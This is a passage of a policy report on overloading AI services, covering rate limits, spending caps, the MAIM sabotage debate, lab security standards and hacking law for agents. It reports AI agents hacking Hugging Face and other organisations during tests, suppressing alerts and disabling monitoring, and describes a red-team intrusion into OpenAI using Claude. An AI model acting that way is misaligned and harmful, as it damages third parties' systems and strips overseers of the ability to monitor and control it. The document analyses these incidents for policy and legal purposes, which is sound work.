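Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the first of these changes to new computing capacity. This suggests that the company was probably using its limits mainly to ration scarce capacity, though they may also have helped prevent abuse.

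The September change confused people because it raised the old limit but cut the temporary one that customers had been using. *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) reported an increase. The software developer Reece (2026) called it bad news, because going from 150% of the old limit to 125% is a cut of 17%. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) had described the higher limit as temporary, but customers who had used it for four months had got used to it.

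Fraud prevention was an explicit reason for the October rule. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that newer accounts may keep the five-hour limit until Anthropic has verified them. Verification is automatic and based on factors including the account's payment record, according to 林 (2026), in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*. Confirming a phone number at checkout is not enough. An honest new customer therefore pays the same $200 as everyone else for a more restricted service, and Anthropic does not say how long the restriction will last. Weekly limits still apply to both verified and unverified accounts.

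### Long tasks and the order of the queue

A rate limit controls a customer's total use, but a provider may also want to limit a single request. Developers can set a maximum length for each answer. OpenAI counts the larger of that maximum and the request's estimated size against the rate limit, even if the model writes only a few words. This discourages developers from asking for far more than they need, but an honest customer can get an error after using very little. Anthropic counts only the output its model produces.

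OWASP also recommends limiting input size, task run time and the number of queued actions. Some providers now have controls specifically for agents. Anthropic limits each organisation to 300 requests a minute for creating agents, sessions or environments on its managed service. Zenken's *Claude Usage Limits Explained* (2026) lists "Task Budgets", a feature in public testing that caps how much a single task can consume.

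Limits on a customer's total use already stop some runaway agents, but only after the agents have used up the customer's allowance. In September 2026 a user wrote on OpenAI's community forum that a security scan had launched many parallel workers and exhausted a new weekly Codex allowance in about 44 minutes. If this unconfirmed report is accurate, the limit kept the scan from using more of OpenAI's computing power but left the customer with no allowance for the rest of the week. A cap on the individual task could have stopped the scan earlier, but laboratory tests have found that such caps also interrupt useful work.

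After accepting a request, the provider still has to decide when to run it. Customers can pay to go ahead of others through services such as Anthropic's Priority Tier or Google's priority service. Google limits priority use to 0.3 times the standard rate by default, which stops one customer from taking up all the priority capacity. Work that can wait goes into batches, where Google also limits how many tokens each customer can have waiting. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the limit is 3 million tokens in Tier 1 and 400 million in Tier 2.

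The companies' rate-limit guides do not explain how their servers divide chips among ordinary customers whose requests arrive at the same time. The ThinkTrap experiments provide better public evidence. In them, fair scheduling kept a server running under attack but made service worse for customers with long tasks.

Customers can also limit consumption within their own organisation. Anthropic lets them divide their allowance between "workspaces", so that one product's agents can't use up the capacity another product needs.

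### Spending caps and alerts

Rate limits alone do little to protect a customer's budget. Zenken lists Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A Start customer using that model at the full rate limits would spend $20 a minute, so the $500 monthly cap would stop them after 25 minutes.

Google has limited how fast customers can spend, a change that Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026) dates to 23 June. Where the limit applies, a Tier 1 customer can spend no more than $10 in any ten minutes. Reaching the $250 monthly cap would therefore take about four hours, which gives the owner of a stolen key or a faulty agent more time to notice the spending.

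Customers can set lower limits themselves. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes an alert, which sends a message but lets traffic continue, from a hard limit, which blocks further requests. Hard limits can cover an organisation, a single project or, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, one API key. Spending can slightly exceed the limit because enforcement is not instant.

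Google was slower to offer a hard limit. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google's customers went without one for years, and that a billing error left some developers with bills above $70,000 for services they never used. In March 2026 Google announced caps for individual projects and mandatory caps for each tier. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, warned that the project caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and that customers must pay for anything they use in the meantime. Google's *Billing* adds that agent sessions and other long tasks may also run over a project's cap.

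Some customers didn't want the protection. Donald, writing on Google's developer forum, asked why the company couldn't "just charge us and let us pay". The complaint is reasonable for a business that would lose more from an interruption than from a large bill. When an account reaches its tier's cap, Google pauses the Gemini API for every project on that account until the next month. Anthropic also pauses service until the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. Someone who reached the cap on the third of the month would lose service for nearly four weeks, the kind of outage that Kelly and colleagues warned about in 2021.

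A monthly spending cap limits the bill more certainly than any other defence, because it directly sets the maximum. If the provider enforces the cap, an account limited to $500 a month could not lose anything close to the $46,000 a day in Brucato's worst-case estimate. A large company with a cap of $200,000, or no cap, has much less protection.

### Detecting abnormal use

Monitoring can catch heavy use that stays within the limits, both by providers, who can compare activity across many accounts, and by customers, who know what their own normal work looks like. OpenAI lets customers request a warning when their use stays close to a limit. Google's dashboards display traffic spikes and daily costs, but its graphs of total costs can take up to 24 hours to update, so a customer who relied on those graphs alone might discover a problem a day late.

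OpenAI has banned many accounts, which is good evidence that its monitoring finds many suspicious groups. Judging the monitoring's accuracy would also require knowing how many such accounts it missed and how many honest customers OpenAI banned by mistake.

OWASP also advises operators to let a service degrade gradually under heavy load so that part of it keeps running. DeepSeek did something similar in January 2025 when it restricted new registrations, which did not require it to distinguish genuine new users from fake ones.

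How well monitoring works also depends on how people respond to alerts. In June 2026, OpenAI staff received an alert about the company's own agents and let the test continue.

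## Whether a rival firm or state would gain from disruption

Nobody has publicly shown that a competing lab or a government ordered an attack meant to exhaust an AI service's resources. A rival company would benefit if an outage made customers switch providers, but most outages are too short for that. A government might care more about slowing another country's research. Since March 2025, security researchers have debated whether governments would attack each other's AI projects for that reason.

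### What a competitor could win

When a chatbot stops working, its users can switch to another within seconds and switch back just as easily once it recovers. An outage therefore does a competitor little good unless some of those users stay.

A hypothetical lab with sales of $10 billion a year would lose about $27 million if a full day's outage cost it all that day's sales, or less if many customers had already paid for the month. If the outage also drove away 1% of its customers for good, it would lose another $100 million a year. But those customers would spread out among the other labs. With four equally attractive competitors, each would gain $25 million a year in sales, whether or not it was behind the attack, and would have to pay for the chips to serve its new customers out of that.

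There is little evidence that outages make customers switch to rivals. ChatGPT's users may have tried Claude and Perplexity during its June 2024 outage, but the outage lasted under three hours. After Claude's two serious outages in March 2026, Anthropic kept rationing use at peak hours until it obtained more chips in May, so any customers who left cannot have freed up much capacity. The companies that complained about Claude's limits in Futurum's survey that November were still customers, but the survey covered only current customers and so excluded any that had left.

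The clearest shift of users that year was the rush to Claude, which came from Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration rather than a disruption. The outage of 2 March came afterwards.

A competitor might instead hope to delay a lab's research by overloading its services, since the lab could move chips from experiments to customers. But the lab could also turn customers away, as DeepSeek did when it restricted registrations. OpenAI halted some of its research in July 2026 because of a break-in, and extra traffic to a public chatbot would not have had that effect.

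Raising a rival's costs looks even less promising, because a lab earns money from metered requests and limits use of its flat-rate plans. Even the campaigns to copy Anthropic's models, which it blamed on Chinese labs, probably cost it a tiny fraction of what it spends on compute.

### What would hold a company back

US prosecutors have charged people who allegedly ran attack services, and a company that hired one would leave payments and messages for investigators to find. At a large lab, several employees would probably have to know and keep quiet. Using AI agents wouldn't remove the risk of exposure and might increase it. METR could work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because it had their messages and reasoning. A lab that told its agents to attack a competitor would create the same kind of record, which would include the instruction.

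An attacker would usually have to strike repeatedly to keep customers away for long. Most flooding attacks end within minutes, and even the 2023 campaign against ChatGPT disrupted it for only about a day. Each new attack would give investigators more evidence and the target more reason to improve its defences.

The target could also retaliate, lawfully or otherwise. It could sue, close the attacker's accounts or warn other labs. Because labs now rent capacity from one another and share cloud suppliers, an attack could disrupt the attacker's own service or largest customer.

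These deterrents work only on those with something to lose. An obscure reseller of AI access, like the one accused of flooding its competitors, could close and reopen under another name. A leading lab has big customers, investors and government contracts, so it would seem to risk far more than it could gain. A firm close to failure might judge the risk differently, and an angry employee might act without considering the company's interests.

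### The argument for mutual sabotage

Governments can accept risks that would ruin a company, and they are harder to prosecute. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance in AI. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear situation in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

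The argument concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* while answering critics. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Those rivals could not trust its promise to use the technology peacefully.

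They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. This could give one state a sudden advantage or produce a system that nobody controls. Either outcome would threaten other countries, so they would want to stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival firm or state could gain from disruption. Advanced AI depends on data centres that are hard to build underground because of their size and heat. Most labs have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A government that expected sabotage would therefore have reason to avoid the most threatening kinds of research or to accept inspections.

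Cyberattacks come near the start of the threatened sequence, which David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarises in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps give the other side a chance to back down and let the attacker find out whether milder action is enough.

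Overloading a public chatbot is poorly suited to this plan, which aims to spoil a model's training or disable the machines it runs on. Automated research would need a great deal of inference, because thousands of AI agents doing research would be generating text and code all day, but a lab could run them on machines that outside customers can't reach. A flood of requests might therefore annoy the public and embarrass the company without stopping the project that worried the other government.

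### How likely the sequence is

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney reduces the argument to three claims and gives a probability for each. In this version, the United States is ahead and China is the threatened state, though Delaney notes that the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims hold | Probability that all claims so far hold |
|---|---|---|
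| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay US development by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

Delaney gives the final 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more. But Delaney's second claim already includes a six-month delay, so on these numbers the chance of such a delay is at least 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. All three inputs are personal judgments, and small changes to them would greatly affect the result.

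Some evidence bears on the first claim. Mazarr, of the think tank RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese officials' thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr does not think either government currently expects a moment of sudden defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to similar doubts, write that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones. That is a sensible assumption for a military planner, but it is weaker evidence than reports of what Chinese officials appear to believe.

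Mazarr accepts that beliefs could change quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word "trampling" for a leading state using its AI to threaten another country's survival, which foreign governments might fear. The paper points out that this fear may grow as AI improves, even if nobody knows whether such dominance is technically possible.

China could also follow closely behind its rivals instead of sabotaging them. Delaney notes that if China can keep up, or steal the leading models, the gap may never grow large enough to justify an attack. Similarly, the Chinese labs accused of copying Claude needed it to stay in operation. A country with little hope of catching up has less to lose from disruption. Delaney suggests that Russia might be in that position, as do Hendrycks and Khoja.

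States have already attacked data centres. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai and that Iran declared 18 large technology companies to be military targets. It says Iran aimed to punish American companies and their local customers, and to threaten further attacks if its demands were not met. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports experts' warnings that American sites could be vulnerable to strikes or cyberattacks, and that US national security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they might lose. This is good evidence that governments see data centres as worth hitting in a war, but it doesn't show that any government would start a war to slow down a rival's research.

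### Whether anyone could tell that a line had been crossed

A threat works best if both sides know what will trigger it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the proposal in the same month it appeared, in a paper for RAND titled *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later summarised their view that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to act.

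Abecassis examines Hendrycks's suggested threshold, fully automated AI research. Once a foreign government detected it, the government might have very little time to respond. A lab could also approach the threshold in small steps, none of which would seem worth a confrontation. Any model that is good at programming is also likely to be useful for AI research, so a government could not watch only for projects meant to automate that research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that coding agents' current work in AI engineering may be an early stage of this automation.

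Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid the circularity, the state would have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks more like blackmail than deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. They point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly what would bring a nuclear response. Governments could start with vague warnings and clarify them through talks or early, limited sabotage.

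The comparison with the power grid is only partly useful. Everyone would notice a national blackout the day it happened, and it would be hard to cause one by accident through ordinary business. But automated research grows out of work that labs already do, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether it had begun.

### Whether sabotage would delay a project enough

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Destroying hardware remotely is hard when it is spread over many sites with different equipment and operators. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has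 seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is small.

Rendall and colleagues are also unsure whether cyberattacks "would do the job". The RAND commentary adds, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses its project whether it abandons the project to avoid an attack or keeps going and gets attacked, so it might as well keep going.

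Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Protecting data centres takes money and time that would otherwise go into research. If the threat is tied to the riskiest methods, it may push a project towards safer ones. A state that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions.

How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could pull far enough ahead, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two are probably only months apart. If a country were four months ahead, an attack that delayed it by six months would put it two months behind. A modest delay could therefore change which country finishes first, but the country behind also has less reason to risk an attack when the lead is only four months. If the attack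 succeeded, the attacker would be ahead and have the same reason to fear sabotage.

### Escalation

The RAND researchers' most serious objection was that each side would study the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney counters that the chips are currently in only a few places and are fairly easy to disable.

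Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence and surprise breakthroughs could lead to war, but they attribute that risk to the race for superintelligence rather than to their proposal. They argue that rival governments would be tempted to attack anyway, so it is better to agree on a ladder of limited responses and keep talking. This is a reasonable answer if governments already share Hendrycks and Khoja's fears. Mazarr believes they don't, in which case announcing a policy of sabotage could create the risk of conflict it was meant to manage.

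Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build AI as capable as people, expresses the nuclear case as the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

smallest prize = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

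Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is what the attacker loses by striking at all. If I is 10 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 120 when the strike has a 50% chance of success, and 1,000 when it has a 10% chance. Hidden submarines and mobile missiles keep π low, so almost no prize would justify a strike.

The paper argues that the race to build AI lacks this restraint. The winner would dominate the loser, leaving it unable to retaliate, and if the winner lost control of its AI, the loser would suffer too, so holding back offers no safety. This helps explain why a state might want to act early, as MAIM's supporters expect, but it also suggests that the standoff would be less stable than the nuclear one. Hendrycks and Khoja don't dispute the difference. They say that MAIM is about prevention rather than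 retaliation, and that they hope only that it will hold for some years, until states can verify what the others are doing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if cyberattacks on AI projects became very difficult, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity as a policy that would follow from preferring MAIM to an American race.

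Two RAND proposals from 2026 take the opposite approach. Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while each disperses and defends its own facilities. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry, and they do not try to restrict the pace of progress. Resilience has a large practical advantage for an AI lab, because any weakness left open for a foreign government would also be open to the thieves, extortionists and runaway agents the lab already faces.

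### Knowing who attacked

Wildeford and Delaney also objected that states may be unable to tell who sabotaged them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is responsible. That is true of the expected loss, but they also want to use early attacks to warn that a line has been crossed, and the target can understand the warning only if it knows who attacked and why. Overloading a service would be an especially poor warning, because its engineers would first suspect a fault or a busy day.

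The target might also blame the wrong country. A Chinese state-affiliated account blamed the United States for the DeepSeek floods on very weak evidence. Rendall and colleagues describe a related danger, that hidden cyberattacks could lead a government into a confrontation when it doesn't know its own systems are already compromised.

AI agents add to the confusion, because the company that makes a model is often not the one using it. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to break into OpenAI as a security test. According to The Hacker News (2026), they took over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached an internal code repository in under 72 hours. They proved their access by proposing a harmless code change, then reported the flaws and stopped.

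Hacktron's account, "Hacking OpenAI", is dated 13 September. By then OpenAI had paid the team $6,500 and fixed the problem, which Hacktron says took about 14 hours from its report. OpenAI said the payment was for the finding about its own systems, not for what the researchers had done to another organisation's software. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) adds that OpenAI cancelled the affected logins.

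The test is relevant here because an investigator who found the intrusion and recognised that Claude had been used might have suspected Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, when Anthropic had only supplied the tool. Hacktron also tests models from OpenAI and xAI, so its choice of Claude is not evidence that it favoured Anthropic. The test did not involve using up computing power, and neither report describes any interruption to OpenAI's services.

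Investigators often treat a skilful intrusion as a sign that a state is behind it. In the test, three people using a commercial model reached a leading lab's internal code within three days, so skill alone is now poor evidence of state involvement.

The model maker's records could help identify an attacker that used an account in its own name. They would help less if the account was stolen, and the maker would have no records of the model's use if the attacker had downloaded it. Even correctly identifying the attacker may not establish the motive, as with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

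Mazarr's plan calls for intelligence good enough to identify who carried out an attack. If the attacker used a commercial model, some of that intelligence will be in the files of the private company that provides the model, and that company may be the victim's closest competitor.

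## What security standards and laws require of AI labs

The main security rules written for AI labs cover theft and catastrophe but include little about keeping a service running. Deliberately overloading someone's computers is a crime in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. But those laws depend heavily on what a person knew or intended, so it is unclear who would be liable if an agent caused an overload without being instructed to.

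### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) grades a lab's security by the strongest attackers it could probably stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies.

| Level | Attackers a lab should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
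| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state groups, in their top-priority operations |

RAND's security levels are all meant to stop someone from stealing, copying or mimicking the weights. RAND acknowledges that protecting a model's availability is also important, but its study doesn't cover that. It treats availability mainly as an obstacle, because a model that has to answer customers online is harder to isolate. The levels are voluntary, so they can't require a lab to report anything to a government.

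Some of the recommended measures would still help against an overload. SL1 includes backup and recovery tools, and SL3 limits how often the same credentials can query a model. Others could make an outage worse. RAND recommends that labs keep all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems. This makes theft harder, but it may leave a lab with fewer places to move its work when a data centre fails.

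Later work has kept the same focus. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels to prevent unauthorized disclosure of the methods and know-how behind a model. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest of the original levels into a standard that companies could adopt.

### The EU code of practice

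The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code published in 2025, describes one way to meet them. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the code promise to protect their models and physical infrastructure against "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". A flood of requests to a public chatbot involves none of these. The code also exempts any model less capable than one anybody can download. A company has little reason to guard weights when better ones are free, but customers may still depend on the weaker model's service.

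The code does recommend limiting a model's output rate, but to stop someone from extracting unreleased weights. It mentions availability in its rules for independent evaluators. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators for their tests if the evaluators "do not intentionally disrupt model availability" without permission and meet other conditions.

The reporting rules are broader than the security rules because they cover harm that a company's model causes to others. The table compares them with the rules in California's SB 53.

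| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days | The same |
| EU code | A person's death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |
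| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Such an incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

Under the code, the reporting period starts when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

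Under these rules, OpenAI does not have to report a botnet flooding ChatGPT, because its model did not cause the harm. If OpenAI's own agents seriously disrupted a competitor's service, the five-day rule would probably apply. By that timetable, a first report on the Hugging Face intrusion would have been due on 25 July 2026, five days after OpenAI's staff connected it to their agents. The two-day rule would rarely cover an outage, even of critical infrastructure, because most outages are reversible.

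General European cybersecurity law focuses more on availability. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires cloud and data centre companies, among others, to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, which can include a severe disruption of their services. Whether the directive covers an AI lab depends on the services the lab provides.

### California's SB 53 and the labs' own frameworks

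The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. This requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer", but none of them is about keeping a service available.

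An ordinary outage would not be a critical safety incident under the law. The definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is a risk that more than 50 people will be killed or seriously injured, or that property damage will exceed $1 billion, in a single incident involving certain conduct by a model, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. A lab with annual sales of $10 billion would lose $1 billion in sales only if an outage lasted more than five weeks, and lost sales might not count as property damage.

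Whether the Hugging Face intrusion met the definition is debatable. It caused no reported deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in known damage, so the part on deception is the most relevant. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception might not apply. The public may never see a report on the intrusion, because California exempts such reports from its public records law.

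The labs wrote similar frameworks before the law required them. RAND describes these documents as matching a model's capabilities to a set of safety requirements. Anthropic's stricter security standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, was meant to make weights harder to steal. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also tied its security levels to the theft of weights. OpenAI's 2025 framework concerned harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far more than a chatbot outage would cause.

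Since the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI has created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals, a spokesperson told Boone. An agent that overloaded another company's service could fit that description even if it did little damage.

### The case for putting theft first

The emphasis on theft makes sense because a company cannot recall stolen weights, switch them off or add safeguards to them. RAND points out that a thief would avoid nearly all the cost of creating a model, needing only its architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running one at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. An overloaded service, by contrast, usually works again once the load goes away, as ChatGPT did in November 2023.

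Labs also have a strong commercial reason to prevent outages, which reduce sales and annoy customers. But much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on the public rather than the lab, so labs might spend too little on preventing theft unless governments press them to do more.

These arguments are convincing when the overloaded service belongs to the lab itself, but weaker when a lab's agents overload another company's service, because that company bears the loss. An outage can also expose a more serious problem, as the failure of OpenAI's package service did in July 2026. Yet neither the EU code nor SB 53 clearly requires a company to report an internal outage like that one.

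### When causing an overload is a crime

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to knowingly send a program, information or command and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorization. The law defines damage to include any impairment to the availability of a system or its data, so a flood of traffic can qualify even if the attacker never breaks in. The CFAA also covers people who deliberately break into a computer and damage it, even if they cause the damage recklessly rather than intentionally.

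Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly do something unauthorised to a computer, either intending to impair its operation or recklessly risking that. Temporary impairment is enough, and the maximum sentence is ten years. The offence can cover messages sent to a service that accepts them from the public. In 2006 the English High Court ruled that a company's implied consent to receive email did not extend to messages sent to disrupt its system.

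EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally and without right seriously hinder or interrupt an information system, at least in cases that are not minor. They must also make a company liable if poor supervision by its leadership allowed someone under its authority to commit the offence for the company's benefit. This comes close to a duty to supervise, but it was written for human subordinates, and an agent that accidentally overloads a system may bring its company no benefit.

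All three laws apply more clearly to an outage than to an inflated bill. If the service never slowed down, a prosecutor may struggle to show that the attack impaired its operation or availability. A charge of fraud or unauthorised access would probably be easier to prove, especially if the attacker used a stolen account.

### Agents that act without instructions

If a company used its agents as tools to flood a competitor's servers with traffic, the law would treat the attack much like any other. If an outsider hijacked the agents, the outsider would be the obvious suspect. The law is harder to apply when an agent causes harm while pursuing a legitimate task. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act.

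Under Justice Department rules, prosecutors charging unauthorized access under the CFAA must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for such incidents under current law.

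Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's agents, they would read like an indictment with a confession. The comparison describes the conduct fairly, but courts have no settled way to examine an agent's knowledge and intentions as they would an employee's. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) covers a federal appeals court's view that an AI agent can't itself violate hacking law, although the person behind it might.

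A lab may find it harder to plead ignorance after repeated incidents. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, argued to Johnson that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this. But a lab can know that its agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that they are breaking into a particular one, so Kajunju's argument supports a finding of recklessness or negligence better than one of intent.

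In Britain, too, recklessness alone is not enough for a conviction under section 3, because the defendant must also have known that the act was unauthorised. A lab that starts an ordinary test on its own machines has permission to do so, even if it is careless about what happens next.

### Negligence and the duty to supervise

A civil claim for negligence does not require intent. The victim must show that the lab owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused the loss. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared such negligence to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. He told Tucker that accountability would depend on what companies knew and which guardrails they had in place, though he was reluctant to call the models "tigers without locks".

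Boone reports that California, in its lawsuit, cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California also cites OpenAI's research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A victim could use this evidence to argue that OpenAI should have restricted its agents more tightly, but OpenAI could reply that even careful supervision sometimes fails.

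A company whose website went down because an AI agent accidentally overloaded it might recover only part of its losses, or nothing. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as a day's lost sales, when the defendant didn't damage property or break a contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows some victims to sue, but not over the negligent design of software.

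Public authorities can also bring claims under California law for public nuisance and unfair business practices, which don't require proof of a hacking offence. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could treat an agent's unauthorized hacking as an unfair or deceptive practice by the agent's developer.

### Bills in Congress

Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both operators and developers of agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the CFAA. 葉 (2026) describes its main provisions in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew,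 or should have known, that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal as well as civil penalties.

The words "should have known" would add a test much like negligence to a criminal law that now depends mainly on knowledge and intent. In a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, because it was testing that ability, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill might also cover an agent that broke into a service and overloaded it, since damage under the CFAA includes lost availability. An agent that only sent a public website too many requests would be a harder case.

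Bailey doubted that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to apply equally to all technologies. The bill's political prospects are also uncertain. Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Another of Hawley's bills, the AI LEAD Act, would use civil rather than criminal law. It would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

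Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the intrusion. It would require leading developers to report incidents and be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use these controls if a system might cause catastrophic harm. The controls would help only once a company knew what its agents were doing, and OpenAI learned of the July intrusion after it had ended.

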